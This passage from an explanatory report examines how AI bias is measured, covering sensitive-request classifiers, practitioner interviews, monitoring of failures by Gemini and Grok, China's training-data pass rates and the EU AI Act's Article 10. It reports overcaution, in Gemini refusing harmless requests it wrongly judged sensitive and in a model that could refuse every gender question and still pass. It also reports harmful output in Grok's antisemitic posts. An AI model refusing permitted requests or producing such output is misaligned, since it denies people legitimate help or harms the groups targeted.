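A fairer test would include both kinds of request and hide the sensitivity labels from the judges. The judges would apply the same rules to every answer and record stereotypes, insults and factual errors separately. The researchers could also test for unequal treatment by sending the same request on behalf of people from different groups.

### How well the classifier finds sensitive requests

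Voria and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify sensitive requests, using features such as the number of sensitive keywords and the sentiment of the text. It was right 91% of the time on held-out parts of SENSY, but a program that called every request non-sensitive would be right 79% of the time.

The published averages can be used to work out how many sensitive requests it missed. Let *s* be the share of sensitive requests that the classifier labelled correctly, and *n* the share of non-sensitive ones. Their average was 0.798, and overall accuracy was 0.910:

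$$\frac{s + n}{2} = 0.798, \qquad 0.212\,s + 0.788\,n = 0.910$$

Solving these gives *s* ≈ 0.60 and *n* ≈ 0.99. The classifier missed about 40% of the sensitive requests but rarely flagged other requests by mistake.

The classifier trained on SENSY did worse on SQuARe, a set of questions based on South Korean news headlines, where its accuracy was only 52.3%. About 96% of the SQuARe questions were labelled sensitive, and the classifier missed nearly half of those. A classifier trained on SQuARe and tested on SENSY made the opposite mistake and called almost everything sensitive. What counts as sensitive seems to depend heavily on who collected and labelled the examples, so a developer would have to test such a classifier on requests from the actual product.

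The main advantage of a request screen over a scan of training data is that it runs while someone is using the system. It would have been little help with Gemini's pictures of Vikings, because a request for such a picture is hardly sensitive. It could also have worsened Google's other problem, which was that Gemini refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. A developer who blocked every flagged request would cause more such refusals. With SENSY's categories, many of them would affect people asking about their own disability, sexuality or mental health.

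### Why published tests often don't fit a product

Developers can also test a finished system, but the published tests may not suit what they have built. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included measuring representational harms in systems based on language models. They worked on products such as search engines and chatbots, or on tools for moderating them. They knew many of the public datasets and benchmarks, but at most two of them used any given one.

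An earlier version of the study, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), reports that 11 of the 12 participants doubted that the public tests measured what they were supposed to, and 11 said the tests weren't specific enough to their systems. Half were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because developers might have trained their models on the answers.

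One interviewee examined a Jigsaw dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that the examples often contained gender keywords but weren't about gender bias. Screening training data for terms can also mistake the presence of a keyword for bias, and a test built the same way would repeat that error rather than reveal it.

Other tests were accurate enough but designed for the wrong setting. An interviewee who worked on a workplace product had to write new tests because the existing ones imitated casual chat. Another interviewee doubted that a general list of racial stereotypes would match those likely to appear in a particular system. For example, a customer service bot may never complete a sentence about which group is lazy, but it could still give worse help to customers who write in a dialect.

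Interviewees also struggled to interpret scores. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Some gave low priority to harms they didn't know how to fix, so a product team may have no measurements for the harms that are hardest to fix. None reported rejecting a test because its results were unstable, although Kumar's experiments with reworded questions suggest that they should have worried about instability.

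Harvey and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional contacts, and few of the people they approached agreed to take part. Twelve interviews can identify obstacles but can't establish how common they are across the industry. The study also didn't compare test results with later harm, so the tests these companies wrote for themselves may be no better at predicting it.

### What monitoring can find

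Google and xAI both learned about their failures after the public had seen them. xAI had procedures for testing Grok together with its system prompt before a release, but the faulty update still went live. xAI said that feedback from X users significantly helped its monitoring. Both companies could also connect the complaints with recent changes, which a developer can do only if it keeps a record of each version of the instructions and when it was in use.

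An outsider who relies on automated flags can miss even a notorious failure. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025, a period that includes the failure of 8 July. A toxicity classifier flagged only 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and none as an attack on an identity group. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them. The classifier may also have missed some, because a remark about Jewish surnames can be antisemitic without containing a rude word.

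Some harms depend on facts that aren't in the system's text or images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studies sexualised pictures of people on X made without their consent. An image generator could produce two equally revealing pictures, one of an invented woman and one of a user's classmate. A scan of the training images would give the same forecast for both. To recognise the harm, someone has to know that the second woman is real, that she didn't agree, and who has seen the picture. Similarly, in an example from Dixon and colleagues, one toxicity classifier harms different commenters on different websites, depending on what each site does with the scores.

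A person who receives an antisemitic reply can complain about it, but a rejected job applicant usually can't see how the system scored everyone else, and so may not know there is anything to complain about. Finding unequal treatment in decisions requires records of the outcomes for each group, as in Amsterdam's test of Smart Check. This program used 15 pieces of information to select welfare applications for further investigation, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl. It wasn't a language model, but the city checked it more thoroughly than many developers check their systems.

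Amsterdam found bias in early tests of its welfare fraud model, revised the model, and then tried it on live applications. Some bias remained, including against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by journalists. The city also gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on its scores for real applicants, so people outside the government could examine the results. By contrast, Rotterdam said it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

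Even good records of decisions can leave out the people a system overlooks. If a city uses a model to choose which benefit applications to investigate, checking only those applications won't show what the model missed, as with text screens. The city would also have to investigate a random sample of the applications the model didn't select. It would then need to find out how the investigations affected people, such as whether honest applicants waited longer for money or gave up their claims.

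## Chinese and European rules on screening training data

China and the European Union both have rules about checking training data before a developer releases an AI system. The Chinese rules specify how many keywords a developer should search for and what share of the data must pass. The European rules require developers of certain systems to look for biases that could harm people, but do not specify a method or pass rate.

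### China's keyword library and pass rates

In February 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a set of safety checks for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Companies could do the checks themselves or hire someone else, and were to submit the results when they registered a service with the authorities. According to SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards, the document set the standard for a security assessment required under China's interim rules on generative AI.

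A national standard with much the same checks, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics, violence, pornography and other banned content, including the promotion of ethnic hatred. Nine concern discrimination, one each for ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and other grounds. The other 14 include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and serious factual errors.

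A developer has to build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. A developer could therefore meet the minimum with 900 keywords about discrimination, or 9% of a 10,000-keyword library.

Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a random sample of the data. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which covers most of the listed risks, the developer can't use the source. The developer repeats this check after collection, then filters all the data using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks. The table shows the tests of the filtered data and the finished model.

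| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Programs check the training data | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| People judge the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Programs judge the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
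| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These figures don't all have the same legal weight. The 5% limit on sources, the duty to filter and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the standard's main requirements. The keyword library, the sample sizes and the other pass rates are in an appendix of reference methods, although TC260 had made the pass rates for training data a requirement in 2024. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the whole standard as "recommended". But the authorities can use it when companies register their services, so companies may have little choice but to follow it.

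### What the Chinese tests can show

Under the standard, people read thousands of items that programs can also check. A developer could estimate the precision and recall of the programs' flags by comparing the two sets of judgements on the same items. But the standard sets a separate pass rate for each check and doesn't require this comparison.

Suppose a filtered corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which readers would reject 40,000 and the keyword check flags 10,000. The corpus passes both tests, because readers would accept 96% of the documents and the keyword check leaves 99% unflagged. Even if every flag is correct, the keywords have missed three quarters of the unacceptable documents. A developer who checks the data with the same keywords used to filter it will find even fewer of them, just as a scan of C4 with its own blocklist would find none.

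The limits may also be easy to meet for some kinds of content. Before any filtering, the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues analysed would come close to or exceed the 96% pass rate if judged only on the harms the researchers looked for, though the Chinese list covers many other risks.

Whether data passes the 5% limit also depends on what the developer counts as a source, which can be a single website or an entire public dataset. If 80% of a forum's 10,000 pages were abusive, a developer couldn't collect the forum on its own. But if the forum were part of a dataset of a million pages, and the rest were acceptable, only 0.8% of the dataset would be abusive and the dataset would pass. The developer would still have to filter the pages afterwards, and how many abusive pages remained would depend on the filter's accuracy.

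The tests of the model's answers provide evidence about the model itself, which checks of the data cannot do. Developers write at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of nine kinds of discrimination. If they write exactly 2,000, with the minimum of 450 on discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 225 discrimination questions. The model can fail up to 100 of the 1,000 and still pass, so it could pass despite giving discriminatory answers to about 44% of those 225, or to all of the roughly 25 on gender.

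The limit on refusals is meant to keep developers from making a model look safer by having it refuse any question about ethnicity, gender or health. The standard therefore requires test questions on these subjects that the model should answer. The limit is useful, but it has the same weakness as the 90% pass rate. If 20 of 500 such questions concern gender, a sample of 300 will include about 12. The model is allowed to refuse up to 15 of the 300, so it could refuse every question about gender and still pass.

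None of these tests links the training data to the model's answers. A developer reports that the corpus and the model each passed, but nobody has to show that the corpus result helped predict the model's result. A developer can also use the same classifier to filter the data and judge the answers, the problem already seen with Perspective.

To address harm in use, the standard mainly requires companies to accept complaints from the public and employ people to monitor the service. Companies must also arrange new safety assessments after important updates to the model. These measures could help with failures that users can see, such as Grok's antisemitic posts, but they don't include comparing how the service treats different groups.

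### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the law classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI that is part of some regulated products. The article does not cover an ordinary chatbot unless it is intended for a high-risk use.

The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying with the law, and work out how to address those gaps.

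The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the people and setting the developer intends the system for, so a hiring model trained on applications in one country might need different data before a company sells it in another.

Article 10 doesn't mention keywords, so a developer can't comply just by compiling a long list of them. It also specifically addresses systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as with Twitter's abuse model.

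But the article sets no standard for how accurately developers must flag bias, and a developer who uses a classifier to look for it doesn't have to publish the classifier's error rate. The article defines which biases matter by the harm they could cause in use, but its duties apply to datasets. Evidence about the finished model comes mainly from other parts of the Act. For example, Annex IV requires developers to document how they tested the system, including the metrics they used for potentially discriminatory effects. Other provisions cover monitoring after release.

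A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may be unable to examine the pretraining corpus. Under the amended Act, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply. This could give the tool's developer some of the evidence it needs.

### The delay and the missing standards

Article 10 doesn't yet apply to hiring systems. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

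Systems already on the market on those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 10 as long as it makes no such change. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. When a company follows a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards could therefore determine in practice how much evidence of bias a developer has to look for.

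In July 2026, the two most relevant standards were still under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. One, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality. DIN, Germany's standards body, says it defines ways to measure whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The other, prEN 18283, covers bias, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026. That draft addresses bias in models as well as in data, including bias caused by an algorithm's design. It could therefore lead developers to collect the evidence about models that Article 10 doesn't clearly require.

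To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies preparing the standards, adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation is positive and deal with comments in the next version. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the process, questions whether technical bodies can standardise decisions about bias and whether they have the legitimacy to do so. Deciding how large a difference between ethnic groups to accept, for example, is political as well as technical.

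### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of information about people's ethnicity, health, religion and several other subjects. Developers may need this information to compare how a system treats different groups. Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced a similar paragraph of Article 10 in 2026, allows developers of high-risk systems to use it when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

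ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* reproduces the six conditions. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. They have to limit reuse of the sensitive data, control and document who sees it, and keep it from other parties. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Finally, they have to record why they needed it.

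The 2026 amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Under Article 4a, for example, an employer may check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently.

The conditions protect applicants' privacy, and the National Law Review reports that European data protection authorities wanted strict limits on the wider permission. But the conditions could make bias harder to detect later. If a developer deletes the ethnicity data after fixing a model, it may be unable to tell whether the bias returns. The ban on sharing could also prevent outside auditors from repeating the analysis, which journalists were able to do with Amsterdam's fraud model.

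### A hiring system that passes the keyword check

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 past job applications and the employer's decisions about them. A keyword check flags 60 applications, so 99.7% pass. Reviewers read 4,000 of the applications and object to 20, so 99.5% pass. Both pass rates are well above the Chinese thresholds.

The company then tests the model on 2,000 new applications, half from each of two ethnic groups. Experts who don't know the applicants' ethnicity have already decided which applicants are qualified.

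| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected by the model | 300 (30%) | 180 (18%) |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 240 (60%) | 150 (37.5%) |

Members of Group B are 0.6 times as likely to be selected as members of Group A. The groups have the same number of qualified applicants, so differences in qualifications don't explain the gap. If the model selected qualified people from Group B at the same rate as those from Group A, it would choose 90 more from Group B. It may have learned this pattern from the employer's past decisions, using languages, schools or other proxies to distinguish the groups.

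The Chinese standard probably wouldn't apply to this system, because the standard covers services that generate content for the public. Even if the company offered the model as a public service that wrote a short assessment of each applicant, the answer test could miss the problem. Each assessment might be polite and contain no discriminatory statement, so a reader who judged them one at a time would pass them all. The difference appears only when someone compares the groups.

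Once Article 10 applies, the clean keyword scan would be a poor defence. The company would have to examine the data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and the employer's past decisions are an obvious place to look. With ethnicity data, the company might find that the employer had hired 25% of applicants from Group A and 15% from Group B. It would then have to take appropriate measures to address any bias behind that difference.

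The company might give extra weight to successful applications from Group B so that both groups had the same hiring rate in the training data, but this wouldn't establish how the retrained model behaves. When researchers at Google DeepMind balanced the data for an image model, most of the model's gender bias remained. The company would have to repeat the selection test after retraining. The employer would then need to track who gets interviews and jobs, because recruiters may not follow the model's recommendations.

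### Arguments for and against requiring data checks

The best argument for such rules is that the checks take little work and happen before anyone can be harmed. At one minute per item, one person could read the 4,000 items required by the Chinese standard in about 67 hours. A regulator could repeat the check on a new sample without training a model. Retraining experiments also give some reason to expect a benefit, since removing flagged text made language models' output less toxic.

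A broader examination like the one Article 10 requires can find problems a developer would otherwise miss. A duty to examine training data this way might have led Google to find the imbalance in Perspective's training comments before launch. Rejected job applicants, who can't see how a model treated others, also benefit if someone else has to look for bias before release.

A company can comply with rules like these without showing that its checks predict harm. The Chinese standard doesn't explain why 5% is the right limit for a source or 96% the right pass rate for a corpus. To meet these limits, a developer could delete every document with a suspicious word, including harmless text about minorities. The limit on refusals might not reveal the damage, because a model can answer badly without refusing.

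Enforcement may also be weak. According to the introduction to the English translation of the 2025 Chinese standard, it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. The EU's delay gives developers more time to put hiring systems on the market before Article 10 applies.

Regulators can also write rules about what a system produces. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's 2026 amendments have banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to developers if they intend the system to make such images, or if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they lack adequate safeguards. Cleaning the training data can be one of those safeguards, but the developer still has to prevent the images reliably. Unequal hiring is harder to regulate this way,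 because no single rejection proves discrimination.

The Chinese system could provide evidence on whether checks of training data predict how safely models answer. Companies that follow the standard measure pass rates for both their training data and their model's answers. A regulator with reports from many companies could test whether cleaner data goes with safer answers, and publish the result. The regulator would also need reports from companies that failed, because those that passed would all have similar scores.
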